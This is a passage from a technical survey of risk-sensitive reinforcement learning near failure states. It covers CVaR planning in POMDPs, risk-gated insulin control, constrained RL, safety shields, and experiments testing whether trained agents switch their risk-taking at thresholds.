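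These conditions fit badly with sudden failure. One of them requires a higher current state to shift probability towards higher next states so consistently that a better result never points to a worse start. The gamble in Chen's growth example violates this. It leads from state 100 to 70 or 124, and from 101 to 71 or 125, so an agent that lands on 124 must have started lower than one that lands on 71. The limit on the value's rate of change also depends on how much the next states of any two states overlap. A failed machine and one that cannot fail in the next step have no next state in common, which makes this limit as loose as possible. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a version of Chen's model with a hidden reserve may still have a threshold, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

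### What a risk-sensitive agent has to remember

For a risk-neutral agent, the belief contains all the useful information about the past, because an expectation is a weighted average over hidden states. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) notes that the belief is no longer enough when the agent is risk-sensitive. Even when the state is visible, a static objective requires a record of past rewards, called the stock. If the rewards depend on a hidden state, the agent may not know its stock.

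Separate beliefs about the state and the stock are not enough. Suppose an agent has received either 0 or 10 with equal probability but hasn't seen which. It now chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 12 or 0, depending on a hidden condition that is also equally likely to be good or bad. The agent maximises CVaR at level 0.5, which here is the lower of two equally likely totals:

| How the two unknowns are linked | Totals if it gambles | Totals with the sure 5 | Better choice |
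|---|---|---|---|
| The condition is good if the first reward was 0 | 12 or 10 | 5 or 15 | Gamble |
| The condition is good if the first reward was 10 | 22 or 0 | 5 or 15 | Sure 5 |

The agent gives each unknown a probability of one half in both rows, but the best choice differs, so it needs the joint distribution of the hidden state and the stock. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this joint distribution, together with whatever the agent can observe and the current discount factor, is enough to choose the best action for a broad family of objectives. They also show that someone selling a house without knowing how good offers tend to be should accept any offer above a reservation level, which depends on the joint distribution.

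There are two simpler cases. If costs depend only on what the agent can see, it knows its stock and needs just an ordinary belief about the state. With an exponential objective, one number per hidden state is enough. These numbers follow almost the same update as a belief:

σ′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a)·e^(βr(s, a))·σ(s)

where a negative β means aversion to risk. The only new factor is e^(βr), which gives more weight to hidden states that would have meant poor rewards so far. Take β = −0.1 and two equally likely states, one of which would have brought the agent a reward of 10 and the other nothing. The agent then weighs its options as if the worse state had a probability of 73%. With a visible state this factor cancels, but here it differs between hidden states.

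The probability of never having failed raises a similar problem. A boiler may have overheated briefly without anyone noticing, and a belief about its present temperature doesn't account for that. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) derives a different summary of the past that does. Adding a marker for past failure to the hidden state is equivalent, and an absorbing failure state does this automatically.

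All these results assume that the agent knows the model's probabilities. Learning them is much harder when the states stay hidden, and is intractable for POMDPs in general. In *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024) therefore let the agent review the true states after each episode, as a robot trained in a simulator can. The agent still has to act without seeing the states, but it can afterwards estimate the probabilities by counting.

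With this hindsight, the number of episodes the agent needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and observations. The bound on the agent's total loss also contains the factor (e^(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H), where H is the number of steps in an episode and each reward lies between 0 and 1. At |β| = 0.1, this factor is about 1.7 for 10 steps and 2,200 for 100 steps. Exponential growth is unavoidable even when the agent can see the state, so it comes from the objective rather than the hidden states. The theory covers small problems whose values can be stored in tables. For a physical machine, hindsight would also require records that survive the failure.

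### Which uncertainty does a planner fear?

Some recent planners apply CVaR to only part of the uncertainty rather than to the joint distribution. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) averages the immediate cost over the current belief and applies CVaR to the value of the next belief. A later paper, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), instead applies CVaR to the immediate cost over the current belief and averages over future beliefs.

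For example, a robot has to cross a floor that has a 10% chance of being weak. Crossing a weak floor costs 100 and crossing a sound one costs nothing. The robot may cross without further information, or a sensor may first reveal the floor's condition, although it must cross either way. At α = 0.1, the measures give these costs before the sensor reading:

| Measure | No reading | Reading first |
|---|---|---|
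| Expected cost | 10 | 10 |
| Iterated CVaR over next beliefs | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR of the immediate cost | 100 | 10 |
| CVaR of the actual total cost | 100 | 100 |

The danger is the same in both cases, but a planner using iterated CVaR accounts for it only when future observations will reveal it, and one using CVaR of the immediate cost does so only when it stays hidden until the robot acts. If every observation revealed the state and the state determined the cost, a planner using CVaR of the immediate cost would be risk-neutral.

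Even a static measure can miss a hidden danger if it averages over states too early. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR to the total of the belief-averaged costs, which gives the same two numbers here as iterated CVaR. Its contribution is to speed up evaluation with a simplified model that provides upper and lower bounds on this measure. The planner can then discard an action when the bounds show that another is better.

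The guarantees for the other two planners also differ. Both planners represent a belief by a set of particles, which are weighted guesses at the state, and simulate possible futures. With iterated CVaR, each additional step of planning can multiply the error bound by 1/α. At α = 0.1, the largest term for ten steps contains a factor of a billion, so the bound is of little practical use. With CVaR of the immediate cost, the error from simulating futures doesn't depend on α. The error from using a limited number of particles does depend on α, but the factor 1/α enters only once. These guarantees limit the error in the estimated values, not how often the robot fails.

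In the iterated-CVaR paper, the new planners lowered iterated CVaR by 17% to 51% on two tasks, although the evaluation looked only three steps ahead. The later paper compared both approaches on four tasks, with 500 episodes each and 200 particles, fewer than its theory requires. The table shows the average number of dangerous encounters per episode for versions of POMCPOW, a standard planner for continuous problems:

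| Task | Expected cost | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Chasing a target near danger zones | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Avoiding ghosts in Pac-Man | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Both risk-averse versions were safer than the original, but neither was best on every task. With a second planner, CVaR of the immediate cost had the fewest encounters on all four tasks, while iterated CVaR had more than the risk-neutral version on two. The extra safety reduced success in the pushing task, where the object has to pass close to the obstacle. The planner using CVaR of the immediate cost reached the goal in 33% of episodes, compared with 64% for the original.

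The tests don't isolate the risk from hidden states, because the penalties were also random. In the danger zones of the chasing task, the robot gained 10 with probability 0.9 and lost 90 otherwise, for an average of zero. A robot that could observe its exact position would also avoid these zones if it optimized for the worst tenth of outcomes.

### Risk gating: acting without a belief

Updating a belief requires a model of how the state changes and how it produces observations, and planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* avoids both. Its controller works as follows:

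1. It summarises the last eight steps of observations and actions. For an insulin pump, the summary includes the current glucose level, its trend, the previous dose and an estimate of the insulin still active.
2. From this summary, a learned predictor estimates a hazard ρ between 0 and 1 for each possible action, which represents the risk of a safety violation in the near future.
3. Five critics estimate the value of each action. Q⁺ is the highest estimate and Q⁻ the lowest.
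4. The action's score is (1 − ρ)·Q⁺ + ρ·Q⁻, so a higher hazard shifts weight to the pessimistic estimate.
5. The controller rules out every action with a hazard above 0.25 and takes the one with the highest score among the rest.
6. If no action is left, it takes the one with the lowest hazard.

During training, the critics' reward also includes a penalty proportional to the predicted hazard.

The hard limit probably contributes more to the controller's caution than the gradual weighting in step 4. The controller compares only actions with a hazard of at most 0.25, so the optimistic estimate always has at least three quarters of the weight. An action with a hazard of 0.2 and estimates between 4 and 16 scores 13.6, which beats a harmless action that all the critics value at 13. In a sensitivity test, raising the limit substantially increased the time patients spent with dangerously low glucose.

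The limit and the fallback can produce the same reversal as Chen's model. With exact one-step failure probabilities and accurate values, this controller would follow the optimal policy in both of Chen's main examples. In growth, the limit rules out gambling near failure because the gamble has a 35% chance of failing there. In decline, both actions exceed the limit near failure, and the fallback picks the gamble because it is less likely to fail. The match depends on a severe failure penalty. With a mild penalty, gambling near failure can be the better choice, but the limit would still forbid it. A fixed limit of 0.25 suits a one-step gamble only if the loss from a fatal outcome is three times the gain from a survivable one. In the example with a gain of 4 and a loss of 36, the right limit was 0.10.

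The experiments covered simulated glucose control, with ten virtual patients in each age group, and two navigation tasks from Safety Gym. The table compares risk gating with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a planner that uses beliefs:

| Measure | PPO | Belief planner | Risk gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: time in target range | 77.3% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| Adults: time with low glucose | 2.2% | 11.6% | 4.2% |
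| Adolescents: time in target range | 65.7% | 56.9% | 71.6% |
| Adolescents: time with low glucose | 13.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Reaching goals: reward | 11.4 | −0.7 | 5.4 |
| Reaching goals: safety cost | 110 | 102 | 37 |
| Circling: reward | 25.2 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Circling: safety cost | 278 | 237 | 106 |

Risk gating kept glucose in the target range longest, but adults spent almost twice as much time with low glucose as they did under PPO. Low glucose is a more immediate danger than high glucose, so more time in range doesn't mean the controller was safer. In Safety Gym, risk gating had the best ratio of reward to safety cost on both tasks, but several constrained methods had lower safety costs and collected less reward.

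The glucose controller was also protected by fixed rules that stopped insulin delivery when glucose was clearly too low or falling, and a rule-based teacher chose the actions early in training. The results therefore reflect the whole system and not only the gate. In 98% of steps, the hazard predictor and a later calculation put the risk on the same side of the limit. But that calculation used the same risk formula with the actual glucose change in place of the predicted one, so it tested the glucose forecast and not whether the formula measures danger correctly. The predicted hazard was above 0.25 in 48% of steps. If this figure refers to the actions taken, as the comparison with actual changes suggests, the controller was using its fallback almost half the time.

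Risk gating took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for the belief planner. Both are fast enough for a pump that acts every three minutes, but the difference could matter for a robot. Risk gating also doesn't need a model, which may be the greater advantage because accurate models of a patient or a cluttered room are hard to obtain.

The main risk is that the controller discards information it will need later. The paper doesn't claim that the summary and the hazard estimate contain everything a belief does. It bounds the resulting error by assuming that old observations quickly lose relevance, so each additional step in the window reduces the error by a constant factor. This assumption is reasonable for a passing disturbance but not for permanent hidden damage. If a drone's sensor detects a cracked rotor once and later readings don't cover the rotor, a belief keeps the probability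 of a crack high, because cracks don't heal. An eight-step window soon drops the detection, and the predicted hazard can return to normal while the rotor is still cracked.

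## How do constraints and shields change behaviour near failure?

The risk gate for the insulin pump ruled out every action with a predicted hazard above 0.25, regardless of its expected reward. Many methods in safe reinforcement learning impose a similar limit on an agent that otherwise only collects reward. A constraint limits the cost or failure probability of the whole policy, and the agent must learn to stay within that limit. A shield, or safety filter, checks each action just before the agent takes it and replaces any that exceeds a limit. Either can make an agent cautious near failure even if its own objective gives it no reason to be.

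### A price on cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J_R(π) among those with an expected total cost J_C(π) of at most d. Many algorithms turn this into a problem without a constraint, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

min over κ ≥ 0 of max over π of { J_R(π) − κ·[J_C(π) − d] }

The multiplier κ is the penalty per unit of cost. During training, the algorithm raises κ when the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

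*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze to show how the penalty on cost affects a choice. The maze has two routes to the goal, and the cost limit is 5. The long route always has a cost of 4. The short route has a cost of 2 if unguarded and 20 if guarded, and the agent cannot see in advance whether there is a guard.

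Suppose the guard is there 20% of the time and the short route earns 4 more units of reward. The short route then costs 5.6 on average, 1.6 more than the long one. If the penalty per unit of cost is below 2.5, the agent always takes the short route and exceeds the limit of 5; if it is above 2.5, the agent always takes the long route and stays under the limit. The penalty therefore tends to move up and down around 2.5, where the agent is indifferent. The best policy randomly takes the short route in 62.5% of runs, which brings the average cost to exactly 5. A constraint on average cost can thus make the agent mix two actions instead of switching sharply between them.

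### Average cost, tail cost and the chance of exceeding a limit

The short route can meet one kind of limit and fail another:

| Guard probability | Average cost | Chance of exceeding 5 | Average cost in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.7 | 4% | 16.4 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 10% | 20 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 15% | 20 |

McCarthy and colleagues ran the maze with guard probabilities of 10% and 15%. In both cases the average cost was acceptable, but the average over the worst 5% of runs (the CVaR at level 0.05) was four times the limit.

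The type of limit determines the guard probability above which the agent switches to the long route. If the agent does not randomise between routes, it switches above 16.7% with a limit of 5 on average cost, above 5% if it may exceed a cost of 5 in at most 5% of runs, and above 0.83% with a limit of 5 on CVaR. The first threshold is 20 times the last, although the maze, the reward and the number 5 are the same.

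*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler example. An agent can move or stay on each of two steps, and every move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Moving with probability 0.9 on each step keeps the average cost below a limit of 1.95, but the cost is 2 in 81% of runs.

They found the same gap in trained agents. A simulated robot had to reach a goal past a hazardous area, with a cost of 1 for every step inside the area and an average limit of 15. In 300 test runs, agents trained with the ordinary Lagrangian method averaged a cost of 14.3, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 141.8. That tenth accounts for about 99% of the total cost, so the agents met the limit by being almost perfectly safe in most runs and very unsafe in the rest.

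### Learning the distribution of costs

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), was an early way to limit tail cost directly. It has the usual actor and reward critic, plus two networks that estimate the mean Q and the variance V of the future cost. If the cost follows a normal distribution, its CVaR is

CVaR_α = Q + √V · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of its cumulative distribution. At α = 0.1, the last factor is about 1.75. The algorithm puts this estimate into the Lagrangian in place of the average cost.

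With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of test runs had an average cost of 14.3, just within the limit of 15. The average return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary method. These figures come from only three training runs per algorithm.

A normal distribution describes rare disasters poorly. In the maze with a 10% guard probability, the formula gives a CVaR of 14.9 at level 0.05, but the true value is 20. McCarthy and colleagues therefore estimate the quantiles of the cost, much as QR-DQN does for returns.

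They also address a problem that pessimism about costs can create. If the agent overestimates the cost of the long route early in training, it avoids that route and never corrects the estimate. It may then settle on taking neither route. In the maze, this loses 1 unit of reward per step for the first 32 steps but satisfies the constraint because it incurs no cost. McCarthy and colleagues saw WCSAC agents get stuck this way and suspect that overestimated costs were the reason.

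Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), uses a separate policy to collect experience:

1. Several critics estimate rewards and costs. Where they disagree, the agent probably has too little experience.
2. The algorithm adds a multiple of the disagreement to the estimated reward. It subtracts a multiple from each cost quantile before computing CVaR.
3. It shifts the actor's average action in the direction that raises the optimistic reward minus the price times the optimistic cost.
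4. It reduces the price used for exploration when the optimistic cost is below the limit and increases it when the cost is above.

The agent's final policy still has to satisfy the ordinary CVaR constraint. Optimism only affects where the agent gathers data, and it falls to zero by the end of training.

In ten training runs with a 15% guard probability, ORAC found the long route every time and WCSAC found it six times. At 10%, ORAC found it eight times and WCSAC three times. McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC learned faster, averaging 230,000 steps to WCSAC's 308,000 at 15%, but they count every failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs must therefore have averaged about 180,000 steps, so ORAC was more reliable in that setting but not faster.

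The advantage was smaller on harder tasks. In a button-pressing task with a limit of 10 on CVaR at level 0.25, ORAC earned a return of 11.2 and WCSAC 10.1, but both exceeded the limit, with CVaR values of 12.7 and 11.4. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC had a better return with almost the same tail cost. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration. It is designed to send the agent to places where the cost is uncertain, which is acceptable in a simulator but risky where a single mistake is irreversible.

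### Safety critics and the designer's threshold

A safety critic estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, either now or later. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one with a Bellman equation that has no reward in it:

Q_safe(s, a) = expected value of [ γ·Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

where Q_safe is 1 in a failure state and a′ is the action the shielded policy would take next. The agent first learns the critic in a setting where failure does little harm, such as a simulator. It then learns a new task with the critic as a shield. At each step the algorithm samples several actions, discards those with an estimate above a limit ε and chooses among the rest.

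In one test, an agent with unreliable movements had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. It could cross a narrow bridge between the pits or go around them. With the risk limit ε set to 0.05, the agent took the detour, and with ε set to 0.2, it crossed the bridge. If the critic was accurate, the chance of falling during a crossing was between 0.05 and 0.2. The task and reward were the same in both cases, so the switch came from the designer's choice of ε.

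Srinivasan and colleagues recommend tuning this number before the agent starts the dangerous task, because trying different values during the task would be unsafe. With the shield, a four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time during training, roughly a third as often as without it. A robot hand rotating a cube dropped it least often with the shield, but performed the task better without one.

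The discount factor γ changes what the shield's limit means, because a failure that is certain to happen in n steps has a risk estimate of γⁿ. With γ = 0.95, a certain failure 32 steps away has an estimate of 0.19, so a shield with a limit of 0.2 would let the agent continue towards it. The shield would intervene only when the failure was closer, and by then it might be too late to turn back.

### ProSh: a budget for future cost

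Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, point out that a shield that only blocks actions can be too strict for a limit on average cost. In their example, the best policy takes each of two actions half the time and has an average cost of 0.5, exactly the limit, but an ordinary shield would always block the more rewarding action.

Their method, ProSh, adds a risk budget x to the state, which is the expected cost the agent may still incur. For each action, the agent proposes a probability and a share of the budget. Leaving out discounting, the shield then works as follows:

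1. It raises each share to at least the critic's estimate of the lowest possible cost after that action.
2. If the average share t is no more than x, the agent follows its proposal.
3. If t is more than x, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest estimated cost q, with probability (t − x)/(t − q).
4. If x is less than q, the shield always substitutes that action.

For example, if the agent has a budget of 1, proposes an action with a share of 3, and has a harmless action available, the shield substitutes the harmless action two-thirds of the time.

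Like the stock of a CVaR agent, the budget can make two agents act differently in the same state. But bad luck can increase the budget. Suppose the agent assigns 3 units to an action whose lowest expected cost is 2, and the action leads with equal chance to a state where the lowest future cost is 0 or to one where it is 4. The new budget is then 1 or 5. Either way, the agent has 1 unit to spare, even in the more dangerous state. This is consistent with a limit on average cost, but it does little to prevent a few runs with very high costs.

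ProSh needs no model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on the critic's largest error Δ over all states and actions:

expected cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

With a cost discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, which is more than the limits of 5 and 10 used in the experiments. The proof that shielded policies include the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments.

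Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated tasks with continuous actions, with three training runs each. The most complex robot, the half-cheetah, has 17 state variables and six joints to control. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a short initial period on the two circling tasks. In the two tasks with a goal among hazards, its average cost was close to or below the limit, but individual training runs could exceed it. Most competing methods exceeded the limit on most tasks. The exception was a method that also tracks a safety budget, but it earned almost no reward on the goal tasks.

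### Learning whether a safe return is possible

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, replace the estimated failure probability with a question that a computer can check, namely whether the agent could still get back to safety. Their method has three parts:

1. Engineers certify a small base set of states, such as level flight at a steady speed, in which a simple controller can keep the system indefinitely.
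2. An agent learns a backup policy for returning to the base set. Its value is βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps and 0 if it fails or never arrives, where β is a discount factor. The agent therefore prefers arriving to failing, and arriving sooner to arriving later.
3. A second agent learns the actual task. At every step, the method simulates the backup policy from the current state, and a final layer of the network changes the proposed action as little as necessary to keep a safe return available.

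The guarantee requires an exact, deterministic model of the system and a starting state from which the backup policy can return. If both conditions hold, the system never leaves the safe region, whatever action the task policy proposes. The backup policy doesn't have to be good, because the simulation shows where it leads. A poor one only shrinks the region in which the agent may operate.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle with three state variables and a drone with ten. Both had to follow a path that left the safe region, so perfect tracking was impossible. For each method, they trained ten agents and tested each in 1,000 episodes:

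| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Heavy penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Safe return, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Safe return, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The last two rows show that where the shield intervenes depends on how good the backup policy is. Under a ceiling of 3 metres, the learned backup policy could recover from 69% of the tested states near the ceiling, and the hand-designed one from 36%. A drone with the learned backup can therefore fly closer to the same ceiling before the shield changes its course.

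### When no action is safe

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the term viability kernel for the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. In Chen's growth example, this set contains every state above 0, because the agent can always play safe. In the decline example, it is empty, because the agent is certain to fail eventually.

Many guarantees rest on assumptions that exclude decline. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that every state short of failure has a safe action, and *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) assumes that a recovery policy provides a safe action with high probability in any state. Under decline, Yun and colleagues' method would have no base set to return to. Its backup policy would have a value of 0 everywhere, so the values could not be used to rank actions.

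In practice, most methods have a fallback, and in the decline example it can lead to the gamble, as the risk gate's does. Suppose failure has a cost of 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. If no sampled action is below the limit, the safety critic's algorithm takes the one with the lowest estimated cost. Near failure that is the gamble, with an estimate of about 0.87, compared with 0.95 for the safe action. ProSh would also gamble once its budget ran out, because it falls back on the action with the lowest expected cost. Under the Lagrangian method, the multiplier on cost would keep rising until the agent was in effect only minimizing cost, so it would gamble too. Without discounting, the safety critic would give both actions an estimate of 1, and learning errors would determine which one the agent took.

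*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different fallback. For each action, its filter learns a value for the worst harm that will occur if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The filter changes the proposed action as little as it can while keeping this value at or below zero. If that is impossible, the same filter moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) similarly changes its objective when failure is unavoidable.

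Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested their filter on a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay clear of a person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the person. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person, although it was never rewarded for falling that way. While walking, it was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter.

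Minimising harm can reverse the choice in Chen's decline example. Suppose harm is the number of units by which the reserve ends below zero. From state 16, the safe action ends at 0, while a losing gamble ends at −34. In all 16 states nearest failure, the safe action has the lower average harm, so an agent that minimises average harm would not gamble. A shield can therefore encourage or prevent a last gamble, depending on whether its designer measures how soon failure comes or how bad it is. For a robot about to fall on somebody, measuring how bad the failure is seems more appropriate.

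A shield can also run out of permitted actions because it is too cautious. In *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues apply the entropic risk measure to the estimated future cost after each action. If the measure is at least m below the cost limit that defines the certified region, the chance of leaving that region in one step is at most e^(−βm), where β sets the aversion to risk. With m = 1 and β = 3, that chance is at most 5% per step, which guarantees only a 36% chance of staying inside for 20 steps. Raising β strengthens the guarantee, but it also raises the measured risk of every action, and above some value of β no action qualifies.

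Constrained training has a similar problem when the current policy is far from meeting the constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. If no small change to the policy would satisfy this limit, the algorithm ignores reward and tries to improve safety, starting by reducing the average cost.

### What the agent learns behind a shield

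In Chen's growth example with a failure value of −100, the agent already plays safe in states 1 to 30, so a shield that allows at most a 5% chance of failure never has to intervene. With a failure value of 0, the agent would gamble in state 1 without the shield. With the shield, it plays safe in states 1 to 30 and gambles from state 31 on. The two shielded agents behave identically, so an observer can't tell which of them would be cautious without the shield.

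Training behind a shield can remove the agent's reason to learn caution. In state 10, the shield replaces the gamble with the safe action, so the agent earns the same return whichever it proposes. It therefore has no signal from which to learn a switching point.

When Yun and colleagues removed the final shielding layer from their drone after training, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%, because the task policy had learned to rely completely on the layer's corrections. When they instead trained the policy without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when it was trained with the layer.

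Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this dependence by adding a training penalty for proposals that exceed the safety critic's limit. This encourages the agent to propose safe actions itself, but the designer still sets the switching point it learns. To find out where an agent would switch without help, researchers would have to record its proposals as well as its actions, and know whether the shield was active during training.

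## Do trained deep reinforcement learning agents switch their risk-taking at a threshold?

Solving a model such as Chen's shows where an optimal risk-neutral agent would switch. A trained network may switch somewhere else or not at all, and its average return is weak evidence of where, or whether, it switches. In Chen's growth example, an agent that stayed cautious up to state 35 instead of 30 would still earn almost the optimal return.

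### What would count as a switch

To test for a threshold directly, researchers freeze a trained network's weights and repeatedly offer it the same safe option and the same gamble while varying one quantity, such as the distance to failure, the remaining budget or the shortfall from a target. The agent has the predicted threshold if its choice changes near the value given by an exact solution. The agent must also be given the odds or have had a chance to learn them. Otherwise a change in its choices may reflect a different estimate of the odds.

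The test also has to establish what causes the switch. A CVaR agent that takes its stock as an input should switch when its target becomes hard to reach, because its designers gave it an objective that produces this behaviour. An agent trained only to maximise expected reward is more informative, since any correct switch must come from the failure state, the budget or the deadline. If the researchers train a second agent without the failure state, which the rescue rule removed for the can-collecting robot, the switch should disappear.

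Ávila Pires and colleagues' DηN meets only part of this standard because its objective included the limit on losses. It switched routes too late as that limit changed. Chen's Q-learning agent was risk-neutral and faced ruin, but it used a table instead of a network.

### Programs that play to win

Game programs are an obvious place to look for such behaviour. Suppose a program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and has one move left. A safe move gains 1 point, while a gamble gains 5 with probability 0.3 and loses 5 otherwise. If the program is 3 points behind, it can win only by gambling. If it is 3 points ahead, the safe move always wins and the gamble wins only 30% of the time. The gamble loses 2 points on average, so a program that maximised its average score would never take it. The switch therefore comes from the reward, as it does for Farhi's driver with a deadline.

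AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned from wins and losses, not from the margin of victory. During its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, commentators noticed that it gave away points when it was ahead. That fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because a program rewarded only for winning may give away points it doesn't need even when this doesn't make the win any safer. A better test would keep the board position fixed and move the target by changing the number of compensation points for one player. This requires a network that receives that number as an input.

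### A bandit with five attitudes to risk

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring choices between lotteries. When their learning rule's risk parameter β is negative, a result below the agent's estimate changes that estimate more than a result above it by the same amount. For normally distributed rewards, the estimate settles at the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

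The researchers trained five networks with memory, using β values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In every episode, the agent chose 20 times between an option with a fixed payoff and one whose payoff varied with a variance of 0.5. The researchers drew a new fixed payoff and a new average for the risky one for each episode, so the agent had to learn both by trying the options. The formula predicts that, after learning them, an agent with β = −1 will take the risky option only if it pays at least 0.25 more on average than the fixed one, while an agent with β = 1 will take it even if it pays up to 0.25 less.

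On the last choice of the episode, the point of indifference mostly moved in the predicted direction as β rose. But the risk-averse agents chose unpredictably over a wide range of payoffs, and Delétang and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The agent with β = 0 should have been risk-neutral but was slightly risk-averse.

They attribute the second result to random exploration during training. Alternatively, an agent may abandon the risky option after a few bad results and never learn that it was unlucky. In either case, neither the objective nor a failure state caused the caution, since the bandit had no budget and nothing could end an episode early. A researcher who found the same slight caution near a failure boundary could easily attribute it to the boundary. Varying the distance to the boundary would help distinguish a general bias from the boundary's effect, because a general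 bias should appear at every distance.

In a second experiment, agents without memory crossed a windy grid beside water, where each step in the water lost the agent 1 point. The share of time spent in the water rose steadily with β. The risk-averse agent took the longest way round and sometimes failed to reach the goal, while the risk-seeking one walked along the water's edge. As in the bandit experiment, a separate network was trained for each risk attitude, so the results show that the objective affects behaviour, but they don't show that one agent changes its attitude as its situation changes.

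### When to leave a patch

A fixed network can move a switching point when its surroundings change. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a problem biologists have studied for decades. An animal feeds in a patch where food is running out and has to decide when to travel to a fresh one. According to the marginal value theorem, it should leave when the patch yields less food per unit of time than the environment does on average, counting travel time. When patches are farther apart, that average is lower, so the animal should stay longer.

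The agents moved through a simulated field with two patches. The reward in a patch shrank by about 1% per step, and entering one patch refilled the other. During training, the distance between the patches varied from episode to episode. Wispinski and colleagues then tested 12 trained agents at four distances. On average, the agents stayed in a patch about 10 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches. They left around 16 steps later than the theorem prescribes, but the theorem ignores discounting, which makes nearby rewards more attractive than those that require travel. When the researchers accounted for discounting, the agents' behaviour was close to optimal.

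These agents maximised ordinary discounted reward, so the switch was not built into their objective. The result also shows that one network can learn many switching points if its training covers the relevant range of conditions. However, the agents could not starve, and both staying and leaving had predictable rewards. Near a failure state, the network would have to learn from outcomes much rarer than an empty patch.

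### Hungry agents

In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) put agents at risk of starvation. Each agent had a satiety level between 0 and 100 that fell steadily, and the agent died when it reached 0. The reward in every frame was the agent's current satiety. Food added 10 to 50 units, and poison removed 5 to 25. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, and some of the networks received satiety as an extra input.

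The agents with this input often stopped in front of food when they were nearly full and ate it later. They spent more than twice as much time standing still as the others, and they wasted less food on meals that would have taken them above 100. Their behaviour thus changed at a certain level of the reserve, without any explicit reward for saving food. But the change occurred at the top of the range, where the cap on satiety matters, and not at the bottom, where the agent may die.

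The networks with memory but no satiety input must have kept some record of satiety, because their estimates of future reward tracked it. Yet they wasted even more food than networks without memory. A network can therefore encode how close it is to a limit without acting on that information, so finding a reserve represented inside a network doesn't show that the agent switches its risk-taking based on that reserve.

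The most relevant choice here is whether to eat something that may be poison. In the hardest version, photographs represented the foods and the agents often misjudged them, so eating was a gamble. An agent with 60 units can do without a doubtful object, but one with 5 units and no other food in sight should probably take the chance. Sokoloski and colleagues compared how often agents picked up each kind of object overall, and found little difference between agents with and without the satiety input. The overall frequencies could be similar even if agents did switch, because an agent might become choosier when full and less choosy when starving.

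### A fear threshold set by the designers

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), the threshold determines when the agent loses reward, not when it switches its risk-taking. The agent had to reach an object on a pavement, and stepping into the street ended the episode without a penalty. The researchers trained a second network on 38 short image sequences that approached the street and 38 that did not. The agent lost some reward when the similarity between its recent steps and an approach to the street exceeded the threshold.

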